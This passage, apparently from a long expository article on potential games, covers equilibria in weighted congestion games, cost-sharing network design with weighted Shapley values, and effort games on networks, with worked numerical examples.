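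For instance, if a road takes 2ˣ minutes at load x, the factor is 1/2 for a car with load 1 and 3/4 for a truck with load 2. The sum of the vehicles' travel times on entry, weighted by these factors, is (1/2)·2 + (3/4)·8 = 7 if the car enters first and (3/4)·4 + (1/2)·8 = 7 if the truck does.

### Which costs guarantee a pure equilibrium

Other cost functions might guarantee a pure equilibrium even without a potential. In *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Harks and Klimm (2012) determined exactly which sets of continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in every weighted congestion game, whatever the loads and available routes.

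Harks and Klimm first showed that an equilibrium is guaranteed only if no road's travel time rises at some loads and falls at others. When all vehicles are the same size, an equilibrium exists even without this condition. But suppose each of two identical roads takes 6 minutes with only the car on it, 1 minute with only the truck and 2 minutes with both. The car driver gains by joining the truck, and the truck driver gains by getting away from the car, so one of them always wants to switch. Harks and Klimm proved that for every continuous travel-time function that both rises and falls, some pair of vehicle sizes produces this cycle of switching.

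Travel times that only rise with load can cause the same problem when drivers choose sets of roads. In one of their examples, six roads each take x³ minutes, where x is the total load on the road. A car with load 1 uses either roads 1, 2 and 3 or roads 4, 5 and 6. A truck with load 2 uses either roads 1, 2 and 4 or roads 3, 5 and 6. A third vehicle with load 1 always uses roads 3 and 4. If the car and the truck share roads 1 and 2, the truck driver takes 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 minutes and can switch to a route that takes 64 + 8 + 8 = 80 minutes. The car driver then takes 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 minutes and can switch to a route that takes 8 + 27 + 27 = 62 minutes. The two vehicles now share roads 5 and 6, the truck driver is back at 81 minutes, and the switching continues.

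The drivers' gains are the same as if they were choosing between two roads that each take 2x³ − (x + 1)³ minutes. This expression is −6 for the car alone, −11 for the truck alone and −10 for both, so it falls and then rises. Similar combinations of roads rule out every function that is neither affine nor exponential. The full result is:

- For two players, a set of continuous functions guarantees a pure equilibrium if and only if every function in it either never falls or never rises, and any two that are not constant satisfy c₁(x) = a c₂(x) + b for some constants a and b.
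- For three or more players, it does so if and only if all the functions are affine, or all have the form ae^(φx) + b with the same φ.

Games with two players allow a wider range of travel-time functions because a road in use can carry only three different loads, either vehicle's own or the sum of both. If travel times strictly rise or strictly fall over these loads, some affine or exponential curve passes through all three points, and the potentials above apply. The network of Goemans and colleagues breaks the two-player condition by mixing x + 33 with 3x². The travel times in the cubic game meet the condition, but that game has a third player.

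With three or more players, the continuous functions that guarantee a pure equilibrium in all games are the same ones that guarantee a weighted potential. Harks and colleagues had already shown that the only such functions are affine functions and exponential functions with a common exponent.

A two-player game can have pure equilibria without having any of the three kinds of potential. Suppose a car and a truck each use one of two roads, and each road takes 1 minute with the car alone, 2 with the truck alone and 2 with both. If they share a road, the car driver gains by switching, and then nobody gains by moving, so every improvement path ends after at most one step. But suppose the truck follows the car each time it switches. After two rounds, both vehicles are back on the road where they started. An ordinal potential would have to stay constant when the truck moves, because the truck driver's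 time never changes, and it would have to change in the same direction each time the car moves. It could not return to its starting value, so the game has none of the three kinds of potential.

Harks and Klimm note that engineers often model road delays with the fourth power of traffic, and router delays with formulas of the form 1/(u − x), where u is capacity and x is traffic. Neither type of formula guarantees a pure equilibrium for three vehicles or data flows of different sizes, even if all links are identical, though a particular network may still have one.

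Kollias and Roughgarden, in *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, trace the problem to dividing delay in proportion to load and show that other rules can avoid it. On the road that needs x² minutes, a car and a truck together cause a load-weighted delay of 3·9 = 27. Proportional sharing assigns 9 to the car and 18 to the truck. The Shapley value, which averages the delay each vehicle adds over both orders of entry, assigns 10 to the car and 17 to the truck. A road operator who charged drivers their Shapley values would create a game with an exact potential.

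### How hard it is to find out

Milchtaich shows that when players have unequal loads, network congestion games can represent every finite game, including those without an exact potential, such as matching pennies.

Dunkel and Schulz proved in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* that deciding whether a weighted congestion game has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-hard. A fast method for all such games would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all its numbers are small. Their proof encodes the task of dividing a list of numbers into triples with equal sums, and it uses a network without a pure equilibrium as a building block.

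### Single roads and matroids

If each driver chooses only one road and no road gets faster with load, a pure equilibrium exists even when vehicles differ in size. Suppose a driver saves time by switching roads. The only drivers who can lose time are those already on the new road, and they now take as long as the newcomer, which is less than the newcomer took before. So if all drivers' times are listed from longest to shortest, the first entry that changes after each such switch gets smaller. There are finitely many such lists, so the switching must end at a pure equilibrium. However, Harks and Klimm show that if some roads get faster with load and others slower, even three drivers who choose one road each may have no pure equilibrium.

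The argument extends to players who choose several roads, provided each player's options are the bases of a matroid. This means that if a road is in option A but not in option B, the player can replace it in A with some road that is in B but not in A, and the result is also an option. For example, a player might choose any three roads from a list, or a set of links that connects all of a company's offices without forming a loop. In both cases, every option has the same number of roads. Routes through a network usually fail the condition because replacing one road breaks the route.

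With matroid bases, any player who can improve can do so by replacing a single road. Each such replacement lowers the list of times that players spend on individual roads, again in the sense that the first changed entry gets smaller. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that a pure equilibrium always exists in this setting. They also showed that if the options do not have this structure, some choice of loads and rising travel times produces a game without a pure equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) extends the existence result.

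Players who change several roads at once can still cycle without reaching an equilibrium. In an example by Milchtaich, a car with load 1 and a truck with load 2 must each use one of two parallel roads that take √x minutes, where x is the total load on the road, and then one of two that take 0.35x minutes. If they share a road in the first pair only, the car driver takes about 2.08 minutes. By changing both roads, the car driver avoids the truck in the first pair but shares a road with it in the second, for a total of 2.05 minutes. The truck driver now takes 2.46 minutes and can reduce this to 2.43 by also changing both roads. The vehicles then share a road in the first pair only, as they did at the start, so the cycle can repeat. If the car driver had changed only the first road, the vehicles would have shared no road, which is an equilibrium.

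This game has no potential, but every profile has an improvement path to a pure equilibrium. Games with this property are called weakly acyclic. In such a game, drivers who choose at random among all their improvement steps eventually reach an equilibrium, while drivers who always change both roads may never reach one.

### Approximate equilibria

A profile is an α-approximate equilibrium if no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of α by changing only their own action. α limits the relative gain, whereas the ε in an ε-equilibrium limits the absolute gain. In the network of Goemans and colleagues, the profile at the start of the cycle is very close to an equilibrium. The car driver cannot improve, and the truck driver can only reduce their cost from 75 minutes to 74, so α is about 1.014.

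Approximate potentials show how large α may have to be in general. *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos and Poças, 2022) describes the method. Suppose that when a vehicle with load w joins a road, a function Φ rises by between w and αw times the driver's travel time on that road. If a driver changed route at the minimum of Φ, leaving the old roads would lower Φ by at least w times the travel time on them, and joining the new roads would raise it by at most αw times the travel time on those. Since Φ cannot fall below its minimum, the new route must take at least 1/α times as long as the old one.

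If travel times are polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, the total travel time of all vehicles, weighted by load, falls whenever a vehicle cuts its own travel time by a factor of more than d + 1. Consider a vehicle of size w that joins a road whose travel time at load x is x^d. It adds its own weighted travel time, w(x + w)^d, and also delays the vehicles already there. The total rises by (x + w)^(d+1) − x^(d+1), which is at most d + 1 times the vehicle's own contribution. The profile with the lowest total travel time is therefore always a (d + 1)-approximate equilibrium.

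A better choice of Φ gives a smaller factor. On a road that takes x² minutes when its total load is x, let Φ be (x³ + 2Σwᵢ³)/3. When a vehicle of load w joins a road with load x, Φ rises by w(x² + xw + w²), while the vehicle's load times its travel time is w(x + w)². The ratio of the first to the second is at most 1 and is lowest, at 3/4, when w = x. Multiplying Φ by 4/3 therefore gives α = 4/3. Linear and constant terms have exact potentials, so adding them does not increase the factor. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik obtained the same bound for quadratic costs in *Approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games*.

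*Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) proved the first general bound, a factor of d! for polynomials of any degree d. The proof replaces the game with a similar one that has an exact potential. For example, if a road takes x² minutes, its new cost is x² + Σwᵢ², which is at most twice the old cost. Later work reduced the factor to d + 1, and *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) reduced it to d.

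| Travel times | Factor that always suffices | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1 | exact equilibria exist |
| Quadratic | 4/3 | factor 1 can fail |
| Polynomial of degree d | d | some games need a factor of order √d/log d |
| Concave and never falling | 3/2 | factor 1 can fail |
| Any that never fall, n players | n | some games need nearly n, up to logarithmic factors |

Giannakopoulos and Poças completed the proof for concave functions, which flatten out as load grows. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2022) proves the lower bound for polynomials and both results for general functions. The guarantees are weak for steep functions. For the fourth powers that engineers use, a factor of 4 still allows an approximate equilibrium in which some driver could cut their travel time to a quarter. Deciding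 whether an approximate equilibrium exists can again be NP-hard for factors below the guaranteed ones.

Approximate potentials also give players a way to reach an approximate equilibrium. If drivers switch only when the new route takes less than 1/α of their present time, every switch lowers Φ, so they must eventually stop. This may take very many steps. Caragiannis and colleagues found a faster procedure that coordinates when players move and needs only polynomially many steps for a fixed degree. Its approximation factor is larger, about 2.62 for linear costs. Exact equilibria exist in the linear case, but they are hard to compute even with equal loads.

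Drivers without such a coordinator can at least avoid very bad traffic. Goemans and colleagues studied games where the travel time on each road is linear in its traffic and a randomly chosen driver switches to their best route at each step. After on the order of n log(T/T*) steps, the expected total travel time is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, where n is the number of drivers, T the initial total and T* the lowest one. Individual drivers may still have much faster routes available at that point.

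## Users who split the cost of network links

A shared cable becomes cheaper for each user as more people use it, unlike a road, which usually becomes slower. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studies a game in which k users each choose a path from their own starting point to their own destination in a directed network, where each link runs one way. Each link e has a fixed cost cₑ that its users split equally, so each of x users pays cₑ/x. The payments add up to the total cost of the links in use.

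### The harmonic potential

This is a congestion game with costs that fall as use increases, and Rosenthal's potential becomes

P(a) = Σₑ cₑ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/xₑ) = Σₑ cₑH(xₑ),

where xₑ is the number of users on link e and H(x) is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x.

For example, a link that costs 60 and has three users contributes 60 + 30 + 20 = 110.

As in any congestion game, users who switch to cheaper paths one at a time eventually reach a pure equilibrium.

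### How much the best equilibrium costs

Some equilibria are wasteful. Suppose all k users want to get from the same start to the same end, and two parallel links cost 1 and k. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching, even though the users together pay k times the minimum. No equilibrium can exceed this ratio, because each user could always switch to their path in the cheapest network and pay at most that network's full cost.

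A designer who proposes a path to each user can improve the outcome by proposing a good equilibrium. The price of stability is the cost of the cheapest equilibrium divided by the cost of the cheapest network. Anshelevich and colleagues use the potential to prove that this ratio is at most H(k).

Let C(a) be the total cost of the links in use. Every such link contributes at least cₑ and at most cₑH(k) to the potential, so C(a) ≤ P(a) ≤ H(k)C(a). Now start from the cheapest network a* and let users make improvement steps until they reach an equilibrium a. The potential falls at every step, so

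C(a) ≤ P(a) ≤ P(a*) ≤ H(k)C(a*).

The factor H(k) grows slowly. It is about 2.9 for ten users, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand.

This example attains the bound. Three users start from the same point and have different destinations. They can share a link that costs 1 + ε, where ε is small and positive, and then follow free links to their destinations. Each also has a private link, which costs 1 for the first user, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The cheapest network uses only the shared link and costs 1 + ε. But the third user's share of that is (1 + ε)/3, so the third user switches to the private link that costs 1/3. The second user then pays (1 + ε)/2 and switches to a private link that costs 1/2. The first user, now alone on the shared link, pays 1 + ε and switches to a private link that costs 1. The result is the only equilibrium, and it costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. With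 k users and private links that cost 1/i for user i, the only equilibrium costs H(k).

The same bound holds if a link's cost rises with the number of users but by less and less, as with bulk discounts.

The example fails if links can carry traffic both ways. The first two users could then take the third user's private link, travel back along the third user's free link and continue to their own destinations. The whole network would cost 1/3, and no user would want to switch routes. For two users in an undirected network, the price of stability is exactly 4/3, compared with 3/2 in a directed one. For larger numbers of users, *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design*, by Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues, gives a lower bound of 42/23, or about 1.83. *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design*, by Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, proves a constant bound when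 every node is a user who wants to receive data from the same source. In 2022, Giannakopoulos and Poças still called the general undirected case a notorious open problem.

The potential does not make a good equilibrium easy to find. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost. They also construct games in which best replies can take exponentially many steps. In these games, each digit of a binary counter is represented by one user, whose two paths stand for 0 and 1, and two more users per digit trigger the changes. If the users move in a particular order, they count through all the binary numbers before they stop. According to *Facility Assignment with Fair Cost Sharing* (2024), Syrgkanis showed that finding any pure equilibrium in these cost-sharing games is PLS-complete.

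### Users with unequal demands

Suppose user i has a demand wᵢ, such as the amount of data they send. Charging each user of a link in proportion to demand seems natural. A user with demand 2 then pays twice as much as one with demand 1 on the same link.

With two users, this rule still gives a weighted potential. If a link costs 1 and the users' demands are 1 and 2, the link can add 1 to the potential when only the first user is on it, 2 when only the second is, and 7/3 when both are. If the first user joins the second, they pay 1/3 and the potential rises by 7/3 − 2 = 1/3. If the second joins the first, they pay 2/3 and the potential rises by 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. In each case, the potential rises by the user's demand times their payment.

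With three users there may be no pure equilibrium. *Network Design with Weighted Players* (Chen and Roughgarden, 2007) gives an example, shown here with link costs adjusted to whole numbers. A large user with demand 4, a medium user with demand 2 and a small user with demand 1 all want to reach one destination. The large and medium users each have a private link to it. Links A and B both lead to a trunk link that ends at the destination.

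| Link | Cost | Possible users |
|---|---|---|
| Large user's private link | 115 | large |
| Medium user's private link | 103 | medium |
| Access to A | 12 | small |
| A | 74 | large, small |
| B | 84 | medium, small |
| Trunk | 70 | anyone who takes A or B |

If the small user takes A, the medium user would pay for all of B and at least 2/7 of the trunk, or at least 84 + 20 = 104, so it prefers its private link at 103. The large user would then share A and the trunk with only the small user and pay 4/5 of 144, or 115.2, so it prefers its private link at 115. The small user now pays 12 + 74 + 70 = 156 alone and can switch to B for 154.

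If the small user takes B, the medium user pays at most 2/3 of 154, or about 102.7, by taking B too. The large user can then take A for 74 and pay 4/7 of the trunk's cost, for a total of 114, which is less than 115. The small user now pays 28 + 10 = 38 and can switch to A for 12 + 14.8 + 10 = 36.8, so someone wants to move whichever link the small user takes.

Chen and Roughgarden show that a game can lack a pure-strategy equilibrium even when the ratio w between the largest and smallest demand is as close to 1 as one likes. They also prove that when w is not close to 1, an α-approximate equilibrium always exists for some α of order log w. In some games, α has to be nearly that large.

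### Weighted Shapley shares

The weighted Shapley value splits a link's cost differently, based on a hypothetical in which the users arrive one at a time in a random order. The first to arrive pays for the whole link, and the others pay nothing because they add no cost. A user's share is their average payment over all orders.

If all orders are equally likely, this is the ordinary Shapley value, and the users pay equal shares. Kollias and Roughgarden charge larger users more by making them more likely to arrive early. They build the order from the end, drawing the last user with probabilities proportional to 1/wᵢ, then the second-to-last from the remaining users in the same way, and so on.

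If a link costs 1 and has two users with demands 1 and 2, the user with demand 1 is last with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and the user with demand 2 is last with probability 1/3. The user with demand 1 therefore pays 1/3 on average and the other pays 2/3, as under proportional splitting. If a third user with demand 1 joins, each user with demand 1 pays 7/30 on average and the user with demand 2 pays 16/30, whereas proportional splitting would give shares of 1/4 and 1/2.

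These shares always produce a weighted potential. Kollias and Roughgarden prove this by giving each user i an independent, exponentially distributed waiting time with mean wᵢ. The probability that user i has the longest wait equals that user's share of the link. Each link adds its cost times the expected longest wait among its users to the potential. When user i joins a link, the longest wait increases only if i's wait is longer than everyone else's. Exponential waits are memoryless, so however long user i has already waited, the expected remaining wait is still wᵢ. The potential therefore rises by wᵢ times the link's cost times the probability that i waits longest, which is wᵢ times user i's payment. If all demands are 1, the expected longest of x waits is H(x), and this potential reduces to the harmonic one.

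In Chen and Roughgarden's example, the new shares create a pure equilibrium. When all three users are on the trunk, the large user's share of its cost rises from 40 to about 42.7. Taking A would now cost the large user 116.7 in total, so the private link at 115 is cheaper. The other two share B and the trunk, and neither gains by leaving.

Unequal demands can still make the best equilibrium more expensive. Suppose two users with demands 1 and 2 can share a link that costs slightly more than 1 or use private links that cost 1 and 2/3, respectively. The second user leaves the shared link, then the first does too, and the total cost is 5/3. With equal demands, the best equilibrium for two users costs at most 3/2 times the lowest possible total. Kollias and Roughgarden determine the worst such ratio for every list of demands. For k users, it is at most of order √k if the demands are 1, 2, …,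 k, and it approaches k as the demands become more unequal.

### Which splitting rules always give an equilibrium

Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant (2010), in *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*, characterised the rules that guarantee pure equilibria in network cost-sharing games. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved much more generally that a cost-sharing rule can guarantee pure equilibria only if the games it produces have a potential.

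In their model, players choose sets of resources. Each resource generates a cost or revenue that depends on which players use it. A splitting rule assigns each user a share. The share may depend on the resource's cost or revenue function and on who its users are, but not on what happens elsewhere in the network. Resources with the same function use the same rule, and a player's payoff is the sum of their shares. The shares do not have to add up to the cost or revenue.

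The theorem covers every game that can be built from a given set of players, cost or revenue functions and splitting rules, with any number of resources and any sets for the players to choose from. All these games have a pure equilibrium if and only if the rules are generalised weighted Shapley values of the amounts they distribute, with the same weights for every resource.

The words "of the amounts they distribute" matter for rules that do not collect the exact cost. Suppose each user of a link pays only the cost that would disappear if that user left, so a sole user pays the full cost and two or more users pay nothing. This rule is the Shapley value of a different cost function, which equals the link's cost for a single user and zero for a group. The total cost of the network is an exact potential, so the cheapest network is an equilibrium, but nobody pays for the shared links. A rule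 that must collect the exact cost has to be a generalised weighted Shapley value of that cost.

"Generalised" means that the rule may also rank players in priority classes. For example, user 1 might pay the full cost of any link they use, while user 2 pays only when alone. Such a game may have none of the three kinds of potential defined earlier. If there are two identical links, user 1 is indifferent between them and user 2 always wants to join user 1. Improvement paths end but no ordinal potential exists, as with the car and the indifferent truck driver in the previous section. For games with priority classes, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replace the single potential with a list of numbers, one for each class, and call the result a slight variation of a weighted potential. "Potential games" in their title includes this variation.

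### How the proof works

Hart and Mas-Colell had already shown that generalised weighted Shapley values guarantee an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove the converse by constructing, for any other cost-sharing rule, a game that has no equilibrium under that rule.

In the simplest case, a resource generates nothing, but its rule transfers 1 from player i to player j when both use it. A player who uses it alone gets 0. If there are two copies and each player must choose one, i wants to avoid j and j wants to join i, so the game is again matching pennies.

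To rule out less obvious cases, the proof splits each cost or revenue function into contributions from coalitions, each of which counts only when all the coalition's members are present. For a link that costs 1 and has two users, each user contributes 1 and the pair contributes −1, the saving from sharing. Further counterexamples show that the rule must divide each contribution separately among the coalition's members, with no negative fractions. If two players belong to several contributing coalitions, the ratio between their fractions must be the same in all of them. The ratios must also be consistent around a cycle of players, so that i's ratio to j and j's ratio to k determine i's ratio to k. When these conditions hold, a single system of weights and priorities reproduces the rule.

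Proportional splitting fails because it does not meet these conditions. When three users have demands of 4, 2 and 1, their shares on links with two users determine the weights. Those weights require shares of 64/105, 30/105 and 11/105 on a link with all three users, but proportional splitting gives 60/105, 30/105 and 15/105.

### Single games and the word "every"

A rule that does not meet the theorem's condition may still produce many games with pure equilibria. Suppose access to A in Chen and Roughgarden's example costs 20 instead of 12, and users still split costs in proportion to demand. The game then has a pure equilibrium in which the large user takes A and the other two take B. Switching alone would raise the large user's cost from 114 to 115, the medium user's from 76 to 103, and the small user's from 38 to 44.8.

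This game has no exact or weighted potential. The higher access cost adds 8 to the small user's payment whenever that user takes A. These changes cancel around any closed loop of moves, so each player's total gain around the loop is the same as in the original game. If this game had a weighted potential, the original game would have one too, and would therefore have a pure equilibrium, which it does not.

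A designer who knows which choices the players will have may therefore be able to use other rules safely. For example, if all users have the same start and end, proportional splitting always leaves a pure equilibrium, and best replies lead to it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also cite a rule outside their family that works in a game where each player can choose only one resource. They leave open exactly how rich the players' choices must be before only Shapley-type rules are safe.

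## Neighbours who choose how much effort to make

The players in the previous sections chose from a finite list of routes. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) study players who are the nodes of a network and can each choose any level of effort from zero upwards. Farmers testing a new crop, for example, learn from their neighbours' tests as well as their own, so each tests less when the neighbours test more.

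### A potential for continuous efforts

Let xᵢ be player i's effort, and let gᵢⱼ be 1 if i and j are neighbours and 0 if not. The payoff is

uᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − δ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly neighbours' efforts replace a player's own. The slope of this payoff in xᵢ is 1 − xᵢ − δΣⱼgᵢⱼxⱼ, so the best reply is

bᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ).

A player whose neighbours do nothing chooses 1. A player whose neighbours' efforts add up to 1/δ or more chooses 0 and is inactive.

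The game has the exact potential

P = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ²/2) − δ Σ xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum counts each pair of neighbours once. If player i changes effort, the only terms of P that change are those that make up i's payoff.

The potential P requires xᵢxⱼ to have the same coefficient in both neighbours' payoffs. The first section's test for smooth payoffs requires −δgᵢⱼ = −δgⱼᵢ, because both sides must equal the same second derivative of P. If i's effort mattered more to j than j's to i, there would be no exact potential.

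A pure equilibrium would exist even without a potential. Best replies lie between 0 and 1 and change continuously with the others' efforts, so Brouwer's theorem, which Nash used for mixed strategies, guarantees a pure equilibrium on any network. No player randomizes in equilibrium, because each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own effort and so has a single best reply. The potential is useful in this game because it helps to show how many equilibria there are and whether players reach them.

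With continuous efforts, an improvement path may never end. If two neighbours with δ = 0.5 start at zero and take turns making best replies, they choose 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. Their efforts approach the equilibrium of 2/3 each but never reach it.

Bramoullé and colleagues also apply P to other games with the same best replies, such as one in which players provide a local public good. P need not match the size of the payoff changes in those games, but the equilibria are the same.

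### When there is only one equilibrium

If the other players' efforts stay fixed, player i's best reply is the effort that maximises the potential P. So at an equilibrium, no player can raise P by changing only their own effort. If P is also strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction, this is true only at P's maximum, so the equilibrium is unique.

P always curves downwards when one effort changes, but it may curve upwards when several change together. If the efforts change by ε₁, …, εₙ, the curvature of P in that direction is

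−(Σᵢ εᵢ² + δ Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ).

The double sum is negative when neighbours mostly change in opposite directions. For a given Σεᵢ², its minimum is λ_min Σεᵢ², where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of the network's matrix G, with entries gᵢⱼ. P is therefore strictly concave exactly when 1 + δλ_min > 0. Since λ_min is negative in any network with links, this condition is equivalent to δ|λ_min| < 1.

The lowest eigenvalue, λ_min, is most negative when players form two groups with many links between the groups and few within them. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players with three neighbours each. In the first, every player is linked to all three members of the other group, and λ_min is −3. The second is a prism made of two triangles joined by three links, and λ_min is −2. The equilibrium is unique for δ < 1/3 in the first network and for δ < 1/2 in the prism. If one player does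 more in the first network, all three neighbours cut back, and none of them are linked to each other. In the prism, two of the three neighbours are linked to each other, so each has less need to cut back when the other does.

If all players have the same number of neighbours, there is more than one equilibrium once δ|λ_min| exceeds 1. In other networks, the equilibrium can still be unique above that threshold. For example, a star with one centre and three outer players has a λ_min of about −1.73, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for δ below 0.577, but the star has a single equilibrium for every δ below 1. When δ is at least 1/3, the outer players each choose an effort of 1 and the centre makes no effort.

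### Four players in a line

For four players in a line, λ_min is about −1.618, so the equilibrium is unique if δ is below 1/1.618, or about 0.618. At δ = 0.5, the equilibrium efforts are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. An end player's best reply is 1 − 0.5·0.4 = 0.8, and a middle player's is 1 − 0.5·(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.4.

If the second player does nothing, the first chooses 1, and the last two, who have only each other as active neighbours, choose 1/(1 + δ) each. Doing nothing is a best response for the second player if δ[1 + 1/(1 + δ)] ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ² + δ ≥ 1. This holds when δ is at least about 0.618, the same value at which P stops being strictly concave. At δ = 0.8 there are three equilibria.

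| Equilibrium at δ = 0.8 | Efforts | Total effort | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active | 0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| Second player inactive | 1, 0, 0.56, 0.56 | 2.11 | 1.06 |
| Third player inactive | 0.56, 0.56, 0, 1 | 2.11 | 1.06 |

At every equilibrium, the potential is half the total effort, because each player either chooses zero effort or has a marginal payoff of zero. The equilibrium with the highest potential therefore has the most total effort. Adding a link or raising δ cannot increase the potential at any effort profile, so it cannot increase the highest equilibrium total, although some players may make more effort.

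### Which equilibria are stable

To test stability, Bramoullé and colleagues let all efforts move continuously towards the current best replies. An equilibrium is stable if play returns to it after any sufficiently small disturbance. P rises as efforts adjust, and the stable equilibria are its strict local maxima.

In the line with δ = 0.8, suppose everyone is active and a disturbance changes the four efforts by +0.010, −0.016, +0.016 and −0.010. Each player's best reply moves in the same direction as that player's effort, but about 1.29 times as far. The disturbance grows until the second player stops making any effort. If the signs are reversed, the third player stops instead. At δ = 0.5 the best replies move 0.81 times as far, so the disturbance dies out.

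In general, if the inactive players strictly prefer to do nothing, an equilibrium is stable exactly when δ|λ_min| < 1, where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of the network of active players. When the second player in the line is inactive, the only link left is between the third and the fourth. The lowest eigenvalue is then −1, so the equilibrium is stable at δ = 0.8.

So when δ|λ_min| > 1 for the whole network, every stable equilibrium has inactive players, even if all players are alike. Bramoullé and colleagues illustrate this with a model of crime in which two separate groups of three friends compete for the same victims, and crime costs a person less if their friends commit it too. At a cost parameter of 0.75, each of the six people chooses a crime level of 0.041. At 0.875, every stable equilibrium has each member of one group choosing 0.042 and the other group committing no crime. Total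 crime falls by about half, but each person who remains active commits slightly more.

### Best replies and gradient play

When players take turns making best replies, each change raises P. With the others' efforts fixed, P falls with the square of the distance between a player's effort and 1 − δΣⱼgᵢⱼxⱼ, so a player who moves closer to the best reply without reaching it also raises P. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021) point out in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* that players who move closer in this way cannot cycle on a symmetric network, even if they sometimes overshoot.

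When all players respond at once, their efforts can cycle. Suppose four players are all neighbours of each other and δ = 0.5. Since λ_min is −1, there is only one equilibrium, in which each player makes an effort of 0.4, and it is stable. But if all four start at zero, each player's best reply is 1. Each player's neighbours then make a total effort of 3, so everyone's best reply is zero again.

Smaller steps solve the problem. In gradient play, all players simultaneously change their efforts by a step size η times the slope of their own payoff, stopping at zero if the change would make an effort negative. With η = 0.2, the four players' efforts rise from 0 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. The rule is uncoupled, because to work out the slope a player needs to know only their own payoff function, their own effort and the sum of their neighbours' efforts.

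The lowest eigenvalue also limits the speed of convergence. If P is strictly concave and η is small enough, the distance to the equilibrium is multiplied each round by at most 1 − η(1 + δλ_min). In the four-player line with η = 0.5, removing 99% of the initial distance takes at most 46 rounds when δ = 0.5, but can take more than 300 when δ = 0.6, which is close to the threshold.

### Unequal influence

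Players may differ in how strongly they respond to their neighbours. If player i has sensitivity δᵢ, the cross-effects on a link between i and j are −δᵢ and −δⱼ, so the game has no exact potential when neighbours' sensitivities differ. But dividing each player i's payoff by δᵢ makes both cross-effects −1 without changing any best reply. The rescaled game has an exact potential, which is a weighted potential of the original game with weights δᵢ.

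The uniqueness condition is then that the network with link strengths √(δᵢδⱼ) has a lowest eigenvalue above −1. For instance, if players respond to δ times the average of their neighbours' efforts, δᵢ is δ divided by player i's number of neighbours. The lowest eigenvalue is then never below −δ, so the equilibrium is unique on every network if δ < 1.

In a directed network, each link can have a different strength in each direction. Let hᵢⱼ be the amount by which one unit of j's effort lowers i's best reply, before the limit at zero applies. A rescaling works if there are positive multipliers mᵢ such that

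mᵢhᵢⱼ = mⱼhⱼᵢ

for every pair. According to *Generalized potential games* (2019), this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a weighted potential.

Consider three players with these influences:

| | From player 1 | From player 2 | From player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On player 1 | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| On player 2 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| On player 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

Multiplying the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 2 and 6 respectively makes the influence within each pair equal in both directions. This influence is 0.4 between players 1 and 2 and 0.6 between the other pairs. The game therefore has a weighted potential with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/6.

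Each link fixes the ratio between two multipliers, and around a cycle these ratios must be consistent. For three players, this means

h₁₂h₂₃h₃₁ = h₁₃h₃₂h₂₁.

In the example, both products are 0.012. If player 3's influence on player 1 were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the links through player 2 would still require m₃ = 6m₁, but the direct link would require m₃ = 5m₁. The same condition applies to longer cycles. Bayer and colleagues call it transitive relative importance and relate it to Kolmogorov's criterion for reversible random processes. They show that a network can be rescaled into a symmetric one if and only if it meets this condition, no link goes only one way, and no link is "parasitic", meaning that the two players' influences on each other have opposite signs. For a network without cycles, the last two conditions are enough.

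### Learning without a weighted potential

One-way influence rules out a weighted potential, but it does not always prevent learning. Bayer and colleagues mention cities along a river, where pollution affects only those downstream. The city furthest upstream can settle on its best reply regardless of the others, then the next city can settle, and so on.

A ring of one-way influences can make players cycle. Suppose player 2's effort affects player 1, player 3's affects player 2, and player 1's affects player 3, all with strength 1. The only equilibrium is an effort of 1/2 each. But if only player 1 is active at first, with an effort of 1, the players can make these best replies:

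1. Player 2 starts, because player 3 is inactive.
2. Player 1 stops, because player 2 is now active.
3. Player 3 starts, because player 1 has stopped.
4. Player 2 stops, because player 3 is active.
5. Player 1 starts again, because player 2 has stopped.
6. Player 3 stops, because player 1 is active, which restores the original profile.

Each move raises the mover's payoff by 1/2, so the game has none of the three kinds of potential.

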